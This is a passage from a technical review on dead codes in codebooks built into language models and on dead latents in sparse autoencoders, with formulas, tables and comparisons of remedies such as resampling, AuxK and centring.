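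Adapting the decoder seems to matter more than adapting the encoder. Lu and colleagues cite CODA, a 2025 conversion method, in which further training of the decoder helped substantially and further training of the encoder only marginally. In tests on VAR's frozen encoder, Fang and colleagues lowered the rFID of their MMD codebook from 1.69 to 0.86 by adapting the decoder. That encoder had already been trained with a quantizer, however, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a plain autoencoder.

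A VAE is a better starting point than a plain autoencoder because its training adds random noise to the encoder outputs, so its decoder learns to reconstruct from displaced vectors. VP-VAE, which displaces the vectors deliberately and runs k-means afterwards, reconstructed photographs almost as well as SimVQ. Running k-means at the end can therefore work if the decoder was trained on displaced vectors.

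The evidence on plain autoencoders is incomplete. When Lu and colleagues gave a converged plain autoencoder a k-means codebook and resumed training, it gradually lost codes. The MIT-led team's networks, which had restarts, kept at least 97% of their codes in use. Neither experiment froze the plain encoder after k-means and trained only the decoder, a test that would answer the question.

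## Dead codes in codebooks built into language models (from 2023)

A dead code reduces the capacity of an image tokenizer. In a codebook built into a language model, it may also leave researchers with one fewer code that they hope to use to interpret the model. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) built language models with such codebooks, and most of the codes had died in the one model where they counted them.

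### A codebook behind every attention head

A transformer carries a running vector for each token, the residual stream, from layer to layer. In each layer, attention heads gather information from earlier tokens, and an MLP block (a small network that processes each token separately) transforms it. Both add their outputs to the stream. Tamkin and colleagues place codebooks on the outputs of the heads, the MLP blocks or both, so that the layer adds a few codes to the stream instead of those outputs.

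For an output vector $a$, the codebook finds the $k$ codes that point most nearly in the same direction and passes on their sum:

$$\hat a = \sum_{j \in S} e_j, \qquad S = \text{the } k \text{ codes with the largest } \frac{a \cdot e_j}{\|a\|\,\|e_j\|}.$$

Codebooks have 10,000 codes by default, and $k$ ranges from 1 to 128. The researchers start from a pretrained model and fine-tune all of it with two losses:

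$$L = L_{\text{LM}} + \mathrm{MSE}\big(\hat a,\ \mathrm{sg}[a]\big).$$

The language-model loss $L_{\text{LM}}$ is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The reconstruction loss keeps the codes close to the outputs they replace. Codes are chosen by direction, which does not limit their length, and without the reconstruction loss they often grew until training became unstable. The stop-gradient makes this loss update only the codes, so there is no commitment loss. Letting the reconstruction loss update the rest of the model damaged the model's abilities.

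The language-model loss trains the chosen codes, unlike the reconstruction loss of a VQ-VAE, but codes outside the top $k$ still get no gradient.

The bottleneck lowers accuracy. A 24-layer model with 410 million weights predicted 50.5% of the next tokens in Wikipedia articles correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, and 46.7% with a codebook on every attention head and $k = 8$, which is about the accuracy of an ordinary model with 160 million weights. With the model frozen and only the codebooks trained, accuracy fell to 31.2%. The codes therefore describe a new, slightly weaker network rather than the original.

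### Why a code should have one meaning

Single neurons are hard to interpret because a model represents more features than it has neurons and spreads each feature over many of them, which is called superposition. A neuron may then respond to several unrelated things. Neurons also take continuous values, so weak activations can carry information that is easy to overlook.

A code adds the same vector whenever it is on and nothing when it is off. To find out what a code stands for, researchers collect the passages where it is on and look for what they share. They hope that each code has one meaning and that the codebook works as a dictionary.

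Tamkin and colleagues tested codebooks on data whose features they knew in advance. They built a machine with 100 numbered states, each leading to 10 randomly chosen others with equal probability, and wrote its path as a string of digits, two per state. They put codebooks with $k = 1$ into a four-layer transformer trained on these strings. Each MLP block has only 128 neurons, but the data contains 100 states and 686 combinations of a state with the first digit of the next one.

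Codes that stood for a state identified it with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neuron. When the researchers replaced the codes for one state with those for another in the MLP layers, the predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state, which shows that the network uses these codes.

### The count of live codes

The researchers also counted how many of each codebook's initial 10,000 codes were used at least once on 10,240 test strings of 128 digits.

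| Layer | Live codes in the four attention heads | Live codes in the MLP codebook | Ceiling for the MLP codebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40, 45, 41, 49 | 11 | 3.5 bits |
| 1 | 293, 367, 657, 460 | 1,027 | 10.0 bits |
| 2 | 1,482, 3,071, 1,103, 1,499 | 943 | 9.9 bits |
| 3 | 690, 282, 315, 1,233 | 247 | 7.9 bits |

Of the 200,000 codes, 13,855 (6.9%) were live. The sample of 1.31 million tokens is large enough to call the rest dead, because a code of average frequency would appear 131 times in it, and a code that never appears is very probably at least 40 times rarer than average.

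These counts come from the setting most likely to produce dead codes, because with $k = 1$ a code has to be the best match for some output to be used, while with $k = 8$ it only has to be among the best eight. With this bottleneck, only 64% of the state transitions the network generated were valid, compared with 97% without codebooks.

K-means initialization brought no benefit, although it had helped a great deal in the image classifier of Huh and colleagues. The paper gives no figures or explanation. This may be because fine-tuning changes the whole language model from the first step, so the outputs soon move away from where k-means put the codes. Also, because codes are chosen by direction, starting codes that are too long are at no disadvantage.

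Networks that started with fewer codes were less accurate than networks that started with more codes than they would end up using. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that dead codes play some role in optimization but don't say what it is. Plausibly, a large random codebook makes two similar outputs more likely to get different codes at the start. If they share a code, training doesn't separate them, because the unused codes nearby never move. On this view, the spare codes are useful early in training, and their later death does little harm.

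In a one-layer model trained on children's stories, code frequencies seemed to follow a power law, as word frequencies do, with a few codes active very often and most hardly ever. Such a steep distribution causes problems for the usual measures and remedies. For example, if 10,000 codes follow the classic form of the law, in which the code of rank $r$ has a frequency proportional to $1/r$, even the rarest code appears about once in 98,000 tokens, so no code is dead. But the perplexity is only about 740, or 7% of the codebook, which is the same as the share of codes that were live in the four-layer network.

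Restarts would damage such a codebook. The story model trained on batches of 96 texts of up to 512 tokens each, or up to about 49,000 tokens per batch. With one code per token, SoundStream's rule, which overwrites any code with fewer than two assignments per batch, would keep overwriting about 7,500 of the 10,000 codes. Many of these might have a clear, useful meaning that rarely comes up.

### Does collapse shrink the readable vocabulary?

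If the codes are words, a codebook with 93% of its codes dead looks like a dictionary with most of its pages missing. In layer 1, the ceiling on a single choice falls from 13.3 bits to 10.0. For models that choose eight codes at once, the number of possible sets matters:

$$\log_2\binom{10{,}000}{8} \approx 91 \text{ bits}, \qquad \log_2\binom{1{,}000}{8} \approx 64 \text{ bits}.$$

A model with fewer code combinations available is more likely to use one code for several meanings, which the codebook was meant to prevent. In the four-layer network, a single code often activated for several different states. The share of codes with a single meaning declined in the higher layers, as the number of live MLP codes fell from 1,027 to 943 and then 247.

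Tamkin and colleagues propose larger codebooks to capture more features in large models. In VQGAN, however, the number of live codes hardly depended on codebook size. If the larger codebooks collapse in the same way, the extra codes will add little to the vocabulary.

The same table also supports the opposite reading, that the eleven live codes in layer 0's MLP block are not a sign of failure. The block's output depends only on the current digit, because in this architecture the block works in parallel with the attention heads and position enters only through attention. Ten digits give ten possible outputs, and with $k = 1$ each output selects one code. Eleven codes are therefore as many as the block could use if the data also contains one special symbol, such as a marker for the start of a string. This is an inference from the architecture, though the researchers report that the codes in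 this layer each stand for a digit.

Giving each of the 100 states and 686 combinations its own code in layer 1 would take 786 codes, or 9.6 bits. The layer has 1,027 live codes, which is enough.

The 247 live codes of layer 3 look too few by this standard, but the last layer has a different role, predicting the next digit. Tamkin and colleagues found that states sharing a code have much more similar next-digit probabilities than random pairs of states. They speculate that at this layer the network stops tracking which state it is in and starts forming its prediction.

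If each state's ten neighbours are drawn at random, about 60% of the 686 combinations leave only one possible next digit, and ten codes would cover all of those. Counting the rest the same way gives a rough total of 100 different predictions for the 686 combinations. After a complete state, nearly all of the 100 states need a different prediction. The last layer therefore has about 200 distinct predictions to make and 247 live codes. The shared codes may be the right ones for the task, even though a reader looking for states would call them impure.

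The number of codes used per token also seems to matter more than the size of the codebook. With codebooks on both attention heads and MLP blocks, networks that used four codes out of 2,000 made valid transitions 76% of the time, compared with 64% for networks that used one out of 10,000. Four codes out of 2,000 can carry about 39 bits, far more than one out of 10,000.

These reassuring numbers may not carry over to language models, because real text has vastly more features than a machine with 100 states. The 24-layer model has 384 codebooks on its attention heads, with 3.84 million codes between them. If 7% of those were live, a reader would still face about 270,000 codes. Most codes in the one-layer model made sense, but many in the 24-layer model appear uninterpretable at a glance, according to the Stanford AI Lab's summary of the work. At that scale, live codes without a clear meaning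 may be a bigger obstacle than dead ones.

Topics also spread over many codebooks. The researchers found 18 codes related to football. When they activated football codes in eight heads, replacing all other codes in those heads, 95% of the generated texts mentioned football, up from 7.5%. If one of these codes had died, the model could probably still have represented the topic with the others. *CodeUnlearn* (2024) treats this spread as a drawback because it is hard to trace which codebook contributes to a given pattern, and uses a single codebook after the attention layer and its residual connection. No other codebook duplicates its codes, so dead codes should matter more in that design.

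Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) object in *Self-Ablating Transformers* that codebooks slow a model down and that the evidence for their readability is mainly qualitative. With an exact search, the 410-million-weight model did slow down, from 14.8 tokens a second without codebooks to 4.6 with them. Dead codes cause some of this slowdown, and deleting them after training would not change any choice the model makes on the sample used to identify them. The second objection is only partly fair, given the precision figures, though Tamkin and colleagues did write their language tests around codes that already looked interpretable.

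*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) places a codebook at three quarters of the network's depth, and usage was nearly 100% in all reported configurations. Early versions without SimVQ's shared matrix trained stably only after the researchers passed the codebook through nonlinear functions. They suspect that a linear map can't balance the model's complex internal vectors with the discrete codes, so that most inputs land on a few entries.

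The decisive experiment is feasible, but no one seems to have run it. Researchers would train the same language model twice with codebooks of the same size, using a method that keeps codes alive in only one run, and compare how many live codes people can explain. Tamkin and colleagues report the number of live codes only for the network trained on digits, not for either of their language models.

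### Codes learned from a frozen model

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate network, CLVQ-VAE, on its activations. This network replaces each word's vector at a lower layer with one of 400 codes and is trained to predict the vectors at a higher layer, four layers up in the main experiments. It is meant to merge features that the residual stream repeats from layer to layer into one code.

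The codebook starts from k-means and learns by EMA updates. During training, the quantizer picks at random among the five nearest codes and favours the closer ones. Its encoder only partly transforms the language model's vector $x$:

$$z_e = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ are trained weights, LN rescales the result, and $\alpha$ is a learned number of at most 0.5. Experiments with other limits, on film reviews and the language model RoBERTa, show why the researchers hold it down:

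| Setting for $\alpha$ | Perplexity at the start | Perplexity at the end | Best validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 238 | 237 | 0.045 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 181 | 231 | 0.040 |
| Fixed at 0.4 | 2.0 | 157 | 0.036 |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.2 | 147 | 0.032 |
| Learned, at most 0.5 | 2.0 | 211 | 0.033 |
| Learned, at most 1 | 1.9 | 63 | 0.033 |

K-means places the codes among the untransformed vectors. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the encoder outputs are still near the codes. At 0.4, the untrained transformation has apparently moved the outputs so far that nearly all of them are assigned to one or two codes. A bad start also killed units in the 1980s, but here the data moved away from well-placed codes. Perplexity mostly recovers during training.

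The settings that used the codes most evenly also had the highest loss, and two settings with equal loss had perplexities of 211 and 63. This can happen because the decoder receives the unquantized lower-layer vectors as well as the codes. It can predict the higher layer fairly well even if the codes carry little information, so the loss only weakly encourages use of the whole codebook.

The commitment loss can also cause collapse in this network. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 1.0 cut perplexity from 210 to 24 on the film reviews, whereas the weight had hardly mattered in the image networks of van den Oord and colleagues. Random selection, which the researchers credit with reducing collapse, made little difference in their own tests. Perplexity was 207 when the network always chose the nearest code and 211 when it chose randomly among the five nearest.

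Perplexity grew more slowly than the codebook. It was 30 with 50 codes, 139 with 400 and 185 with 1,200. (The paper's other tests on the same data and model give about 210 for 400 codes, so differences between runs are large.) Garg and colleagues call the ratio of perplexity to codebook size "utilization", but it doesn't measure how many codes are dead. They argue that a small codebook forces several concepts to share a code and that a large one may split concepts up. They tested this by measuring how much worse a classifier performs when they remove a code's direction from a sentence's representation, and did not measure how readable the codes are.

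Data-based initialization did help here. In the same removal test, across four language models and three datasets, k-means had the largest effect in 7 of 12 cases, a variant that clusters by direction in 3, and random starting codes in 2. When four language models rated the codes as explanations, the directional variant won 62.5% of its pairwise comparisons, against 58.3% for ordinary k-means and 25.0% for random codes. The result probably differs from Codebook Features because the language model is frozen and the encoder can change its vectors only partly, so codes that start among the data are more likely to stay there. The comparison doesn't include code usage, so it can't show whether random starts did worse because more of their codes died.

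To check that codes represent concepts, the researchers measured label purity. Each word takes the label of its sentence, such as a positive or negative review, and a code's purity is the share of its words that have the most common label. Average purity was 0.60 to 0.76 on the two tasks with two labels and 0.35 to 0.47 on a news task with four labels, compared with chance levels that the researchers put at 0.50 and 0.25. The word "entertainment" was assigned to one code in a negative review and to another in a positive one. Of the words assigned to the first code, 91% came from negative reviews, and 97% of those assigned to the second came from positive reviews.

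However, the chance level is too low for rare codes. The test leaves out codes with fewer than five words, but a code with exactly five would average a purity of 0.69 even with random labels, because five words can't split evenly. Some of the codes with perfect purity may be this rare. The exclusion also removes every dead code, so purity describes the codes that remain and not how many there are. A code can also be pure without having a single meaning, since a code for praise of actors and a code for everything positive would both score 1.

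In the human study, 14 people saw word clouds made from the words assigned to a code and guessed how the model had classified the review. Their guesses matched the model 78% of the time for CLVQ-VAE and 54%, close to chance, for an older clustering method. They also agreed with each other more when using CLVQ-VAE's word clouds (a kappa of 0.86 against 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they all judged the same 19 reviews, so the 24-point gap is four or five reviews. The study supports the claim that people can tell positive codes from negative ones, but it didn't test finer meanings or vary the number of live codes.

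### Codes as reasoning steps

Since 2025, researchers have also used codes as tokens for a model's reasoning. Language models usually solve hard problems by writing long intermediate steps, which is slow. *Token Assorted* (2025) uses a VQ-VAE to compress chunks of this text into a smaller number of codes, and the model learns to reason in a mixture of codes and words.

Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, turn written reasoning steps into an image, encode it with a network built for reading documents, and replace the resulting vectors with codes from a codebook of 10,000. They guard against collapse in three ways. They initialize the codebook by clustering features from reasoning texts, to prevent early collapse. They add random noise to each vector before the lookup, which spreads the choices over more codes. For the first epoch, they also train the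 decoder on the unquantized vectors, with a weight that falls from 1 to 0. The codes then join the language model's vocabulary, and the model learns to generate them before it gives an answer.

A model with 4 billion weights correctly answered 63.3% of a set of school mathematics problems after an average of 6.5 codes. It answered 81.2% correctly with written steps averaging 127 tokens, and 26.2% with no steps.

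Accuracy improved as the vocabulary grew from 2,500 to 10,000 codes, then stayed about level up to 40,000. The researchers suggest that large codebooks contain underused codes, but they don't report codebook usage or perplexity. The results fit equally well with the explanation that a larger vocabulary makes the language model choose among more codes after training on the same amount of data. Lin and colleagues explained a similar limit in image generation this way.

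The claim that these codes are readable is based on a decoder that translates a whole sequence of codes back into text, rather than on the meanings of individual codes. The translations often keep the arithmetic but change the details, for example replacing "Eliza" with "Ethan" or metres with miles. This may be partly because the codes can't hold enough information. At 13.3 bits per code, 6.5 codes can carry at most 86 bits, and the decoder doesn't see the question, so it has to guess the names. If 93% of the codes were dead, the maximum would fall by another 25 bits.

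Some translations fail altogether. In a problem about the profits from a lemon tree, the model correctly answered 1 year, but the decoded steps multiplied the tree's cost by the price of a lemon and then by 12. Chang, Liu and colleagues regard this as noise in the reconstruction, but a reader who relied on those steps would misunderstand how the model got its answer.

*Thinking Without Words* (2026) uses no codebook. Its reasoning tokens are new entries in the model's vocabulary, and the model learns how to use them instead of reproducing a compressed version of written steps. Without a nearest-neighbour lookup, no token can lose its inputs to a closer neighbour, but the model may still never generate some of the tokens.

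Code usage would be easy to measure for the tokens of Chang, Liu and colleagues. Their 385,000 mathematics training examples, at 6.5 codes each, would give about 2.5 million tokens, an average of 250 per code, which is enough to distinguish most dead codes from rare ones.

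## Dead latents in sparse autoencoders compared with dead codes (from 2023)

Sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for studying a language model's internal activations, also have dead units. Researchers leave the language model unchanged, collect the vectors it produces at one layer, and train a separate network to rebuild each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Each entry in the list is called a latent. As with codes, they hope that each latent will represent one concept. A latent is dead if it never activates over a stated sample of inputs.

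Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a top-k version. Its encoder gives every latent a score, keeps the $k$ highest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies the direction of each kept latent by its score and adds up the results:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b.$$

Here $x$ is the language model's vector and $b$ is a learned offset. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. For a selected latent with encoder weights $w_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, the gradients are

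$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -2\,\big(d_i\cdot(x-\hat x)\big)(x-b), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial d_i} = -2\,z_i\,(x-\hat x).$$

In a top-$k$ sparse autoencoder, an unselected latent has its score set to 0, so its direction adds nothing to the reconstruction, and a small change to its weights would not alter that. A latent that never reaches the top $k$ therefore gets no gradient, just like a code that is never the nearest to an encoder output.

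Earlier sparse autoencoders had no fixed $k$. They used the ReLU function, which keeps every positive score, and penalized the total activation. A latent in such a network can die even if no other latent outscores it, because it also receives no gradient when its score is negative on every input.

### Resampling and the auxiliary loss

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained ReLU autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer. They revived dead latents by resampling:

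1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, list the latents that have not activated in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one of these inputs with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale that input to length 1 and use it as the latent's decoder direction.
5. Point the latent's encoder weights the same way, at a fifth of the average length for live latents, and set its bias to zero.
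6. Reset the optimizer's running averages for every weight that changed.

This differs from restarts in image and audio codebooks mainly in step 3, which favours inputs that the network reconstructs poorly instead of choosing uniformly at random, much as k-means++ does. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn. The short encoder weights in step 5 make the new latent activate only weakly at first. Even so, the loss spiked after each resampling, and training diverged if resampling was too frequent. The last resampling came a tenth of the way through the 1-million-step run.

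Gao and colleagues replaced the sudden overwriting with an extra loss, often called AuxK, that gives dead latents a task of their own:

1. Flag a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens.
2. Compute the error that the live latents leave, $e = x - \hat x$.
3. Select the 512 dead latents with the highest scores and use them to build an estimate $\hat e$ of that error.
4. Add $\tfrac{1}{32}\|e - \hat e\|^2$ to the training loss.

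The selected dead latents receive a gradient that turns them towards what the live ones fail to reconstruct, which adds about 10% to the computation. The researchers also started each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. Without remedies, up to 90% of the latents died in their tests. With both, 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million latents and was trained on GPT-4's internal vectors. They contrast this with a 34-million-latent autoencoder from Anthropic, also from 2024, in which only 12 million latents were alive.

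### Latents that activate but mean nothing

Bricken and colleagues counted dead latents over a window of 12,500 steps with batches of 8,192 vectors. This covered about 102 million vectors, about ten times the 10 million tokens used in the later rule. A latent that activates on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of being counted as dead under the later rule and almost no chance under the earlier one.

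Bricken and colleagues plotted how often each latent in their sparse autoencoders activated and often found two clusters. In one autoencoder, the rarer cluster centred on about one token in 10 million and the other on about one in 100,000. Almost all latents in the more frequent cluster were interpretable, while almost none in the rarer cluster were. They regard the rarer cluster as an artefact of training.

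In a replication published with the paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found no dead latents, so the autoencoder had full usage by the usual count. But more than half of the latents were in a cluster where each activated on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all the latents in this cluster had the same encoder direction, and 95% of them activated together on one input.

Artificial data makes it easier to tell rare latents from dead ones. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate vectors of 768 numbers from 16,384 known features, the rarest of which appears about once in 2,000 samples. A latent that tracked any of these features would almost certainly activate within 20,000 samples, so one that doesn't is almost certainly either dead or tracking nothing real. The researchers also attribute a drop in the quality of Matryoshka autoencoders, which must rebuild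 each input from the first part of their list of latents as well as from the full list, to dead latents when only a few latents may be used per input.

### Dead before the first training step

Resampling and AuxK both treat death as something that happens during training. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that in some models most latents are dead before training starts. With identical settings, almost no latents were dead on the language model GPT-2, while 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

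The cause is a large constant offset in the vectors. Suppose that one number in every vector is about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A latent whose weight on that number is +0.01 gets +10 from it on every input and always activates. One with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never does. In general, if $\mu$ is the mean vector and the offset $b$ starts at zero, each score splits into two parts:

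$$w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{same for every input}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}}.$$

Simon and colleagues measure the offset as $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a large $\gamma$, random starting weights and $n$ latents, they derive the share that never reach the top $k$:

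$$P(\text{dead}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian and $C$ is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. With 64 of 8,192 latents active at a time, the formula gives 98% at $\gamma = 15$, roughly AlphaFold3's value, and 97% at $\gamma = 8$, the value for a middle layer of the protein model ESM3. The measured rates were 98% and 83%. The formula probably overshoots on ESM3 because real vectors have more extreme values than a Gaussian, which occasionally activate a latent that the formula counts as dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of latents that never reached the top $k$ was 0.89.

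Initializing $b$ at the centre of the data removes the offset. Without an auxiliary loss, this change cut the initial share of dead latents from 83% to almost none on ESM3 and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. Because only the offset changed, this is strong evidence that the offset caused those deaths.

Training can also learn the right $b$, but slowly. On artificial data, $b$ had covered 99% of the distance to the mean after about 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had covered only 50 to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75 to 90% of the latents were still dead. AuxK helps little here because it also ignores negative scores. It mainly keeps the scores of live latents from falling below zero as they shrink during training. On ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK. With centring, almost none were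 dead at any point.

Bricken and colleagues had already initialized $b$ at the centre of their data in 2023, and Gao and colleagues did the same. Simon and colleagues report that later releases from Anthropic dropped this step. They found no earlier explanation of when it matters.

### Vectors that vary in too few directions

Centring failed on one model in the suite, the DNA model Evo1, where 73% of latents were still dead at the start of training and about 58% at the end. Four of the 4,096 principal directions held 99% of the variance, so only latents aligned with those four could reach the top $k$. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction removed the remaining dead latents.

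Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a milder version of this inside ordinary language models. They measured effective rank by applying the perplexity formula to the singular values, which record how strongly the vectors vary in each direction. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The table shows the share of dead latents in autoencoders trained on Llama-3.1-8B with 32 latents active per input.

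| Source of the vectors | Effective rank, out of 4,096 | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 68.7% | 79.9% | 87.2% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 61.3% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 58.5% | 70.5% | 78.8% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.4% |

Quadrupling the dictionary for layer 15's attention output raised the number of live latents only from about 5,100 to 8,400. This resembles VQGAN, where the number of live codes hardly depended on codebook size.

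But rank can't be the whole explanation. The residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank, yet one autoencoder lost up to 61% of its latents and the other at most 1.4%. Wang and colleagues leave open how low rank would cause latents to die.

Their remedy, active subspace initialization, finds the 768 directions, out of 4,096, in which a sample of vectors varies most and projects the random starting latents onto them. With 50 latents active per input, it left only 4 of 32,768 latents dead on layer 15's attention output. With 1 million latents, many still died until the researchers also changed the optimizer.

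Adam, the usual optimizer, computes each step from running averages of past gradients and their squares, which keep decaying while a latent is inactive. By Adam's formula with the standard settings, the first step after a long inactive period is about three times as large as a step under a steady gradient. A long-unused code jumps similarly under the EMA update. SparseAdam updates the averages only when the latent has a gradient. Together, the two changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an autoencoder with 1 million latents.

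### Similar directions, or another offset?

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, propose a different cause. When many directions in the dictionary are similar, a tiny change in an input can abruptly change the best sparse combination for it. They argue that a single-layer encoder can't learn a mapping with such abrupt changes, and that this starves some latents of activations.

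One experiment used artificial vectors, each a sum of 16 out of 1,024 known directions. When the directions were unrelated, every method did reasonably well. When they were very similar, more than 95% of the latents in a top-k autoencoder died. About 41% died with the proposed method, which adds a squared penalty and penalizes rarely used latents more for activating. None of the methods used resampling or an auxiliary loss.

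The offset problem may also be present in this experiment, because the researchers made the directions similar by mixing the same vector into all of them. If all 16 strengths are 1, that vector adds a component to every input that is about 12 times as long as the part that varies. At $\gamma = 12$ and $k = 16$, the formula of Simon and colleagues predicts about 96% dead latents before training starts. Centring the artificial data would separate the effect of the offset from the effect of similar directions.

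### Codes and latents side by side

| | Code in a VQ-VAE | Latent in a sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| What wins | The code nearest to the encoder output | The $k$ highest scores, or every positive score |
| What a unit stores | One vector, used both for matching and as output | One direction for matching and another for output |
| What it adds when active | The same vector every time | Its direction, multiplied by a strength that varies |
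| Inputs during training | Move as the encoder learns | Come from a frozen model |

A latent's activation varies in strength, so one latent can represent both a weak and a strong version of a concept, while a codebook would need several codes to do this. This also makes a latent harder to interpret than a code, which is either on or off.

The formula for the offset carries over to codebooks almost unchanged. With the encoder output written as $z = \mu + (z - \mu)$, the squared distance to code $e_j$ is

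$$\|z-e_j\|^2 = \|z\|^2 - 2\,\mu\cdot e_j - 2\,(z-\mu)\cdot e_j + \|e_j\|^2.$$

The term $\mu\cdot e_j$ is the same for every input, so a large mean favours the same few codes each time. In a simulation with a $\gamma$ of 5, Fang and colleagues shifted the outputs by 5 in every coordinate, and ordinary methods did badly. Huh and colleagues use a counterpart of centring, a shared shift that moves the whole codebook by a running mean. Starting codes at a k-means solution has a similar effect and also confines them to the directions in which the data varies.

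AuxK doesn't transfer to a network that picks one code per vector. Suppose an output at 2.4 is assigned to a code at 1.7, which leaves an error of 0.7. A dead latent trained to rebuild that error is useful because the decoder can add 0.7 to 1.7. A dead code trained the same way would move to 0.7, which is farther from the output than the code at 1.7. It should move towards 2.4 instead, as it does under the neighbour loss in *NSVQ*. AuxK could work unchanged in Codebook Features models that add up several codes, or in a chain of codebooks.

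SparseAdam could help a codebook trained by gradient descent with Adam, but not one trained with EMA updates. Rewarding even use of codes is common in codebook training but looks like a poor fit for sparse autoencoders, because researchers want latents for rare concepts as well as common ones.

Choosing by direction went the other way, from image codebooks in 2021 to sparse autoencoders. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that an ordinary score grows with the length of the input, although most language models rescale their vectors before each layer reads them. They replaced it with

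$$s_i(x) = e^{b_i}\,\|x\|^{a_i}\cos(x, w_i) + c_i,$$

where $x$ is the centred input and $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ are learned. At $a_i = 0$ only direction counts, and at $a_i = 1$ the score is the ordinary one up to a scale. No latent learned an $a_i$ above 0.5. Without AuxK, the new score cut death in three layers of the language model Qwen3-8B from 61.0% to 41.1%, from 82.8% to 72.4% and from 78.3% to 28.1%. In Gemma-2-2B, between 54% and 69% of ordinary latents died, compared with at most 0.1% under the new score. As with image codes, discarding length altogether worked badly, because the decoder needs it to rebuild the vector.

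### What frozen inputs imply for codebooks

Encoder drift cannot explain dead latents, because the language model doesn't change while the autoencoder trains and its vectors keep the same distribution throughout. Yet sparse autoencoders have lost 90% of their units, the same share as badly collapsed codebooks. A bad start, combined with a rule that updates only the selected units, is therefore enough to cause this much collapse, so drift is not the only thing to check when a codebook collapses. A large $\gamma$ in the first batches of encoder outputs would be an easily computed warning sign.

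The same experiments also support drift as an additional cause of dead codes in codebooks. Lu and colleagues' k-means codebook gradually lost codes, but there was no matching run with a frozen encoder. The centred autoencoder on ESM3 is a rough substitute because it also started with nearly every unit alive and its inputs stayed fixed. Almost none of its units died.

The comparison is imperfect because up to $k$ latents can be chosen for each input, and a latent's strength can adjust smoothly. Latents can also die even when the inputs are frozen. Simon and colleagues report that a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty can kill latents even if none are dead at the start, and Bricken and colleagues found that longer training killed more of them. But these deaths come from the autoencoder's own updates, whereas a codebook is subject to both its own updates and drift.

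### Are revived units worth having?

AuxK is effective at keeping latents alive, but the revived latents may contribute little. Wang and colleagues compared it with their own initialization method on sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on Llama-3.1-8B's attention outputs. The error in the table is relative to the error from always predicting the mean vector.

| Layer | Method | Dead latents | Reconstruction error |
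|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Plain top-k | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| 15 | AuxK | 55 | 0.322 |
| 15 | Active subspace start | 4 | 0.317 |
| 7 | Plain top-k | 25,836 | 0.329 |
| 7 | AuxK | 98 | 0.298 |
| 7 | Active subspace start | 5,308 | 0.289 |

On layer 15, AuxK doubled the number of live latents but lowered the error by only 3%. On layer 7, active subspace initialization left 5,308 latents dead but had a lower error than AuxK, which left 98 dead.

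Wang and colleagues also rated randomly chosen latents for how consistent their activating examples were, without knowing which autoencoder each came from. With the new start, 31 of 50 latents scored 4 or 5 out of 5, compared with 30 of 50 for the plain version. If about half of the live latents existed only because of the new start, and all of those were meaningless, the count with the new start should have been nearer 15. This is reasonable evidence that the extra latents are about as readable as the others, though 50 latents per autoencoder is too few to detect a modest difference.

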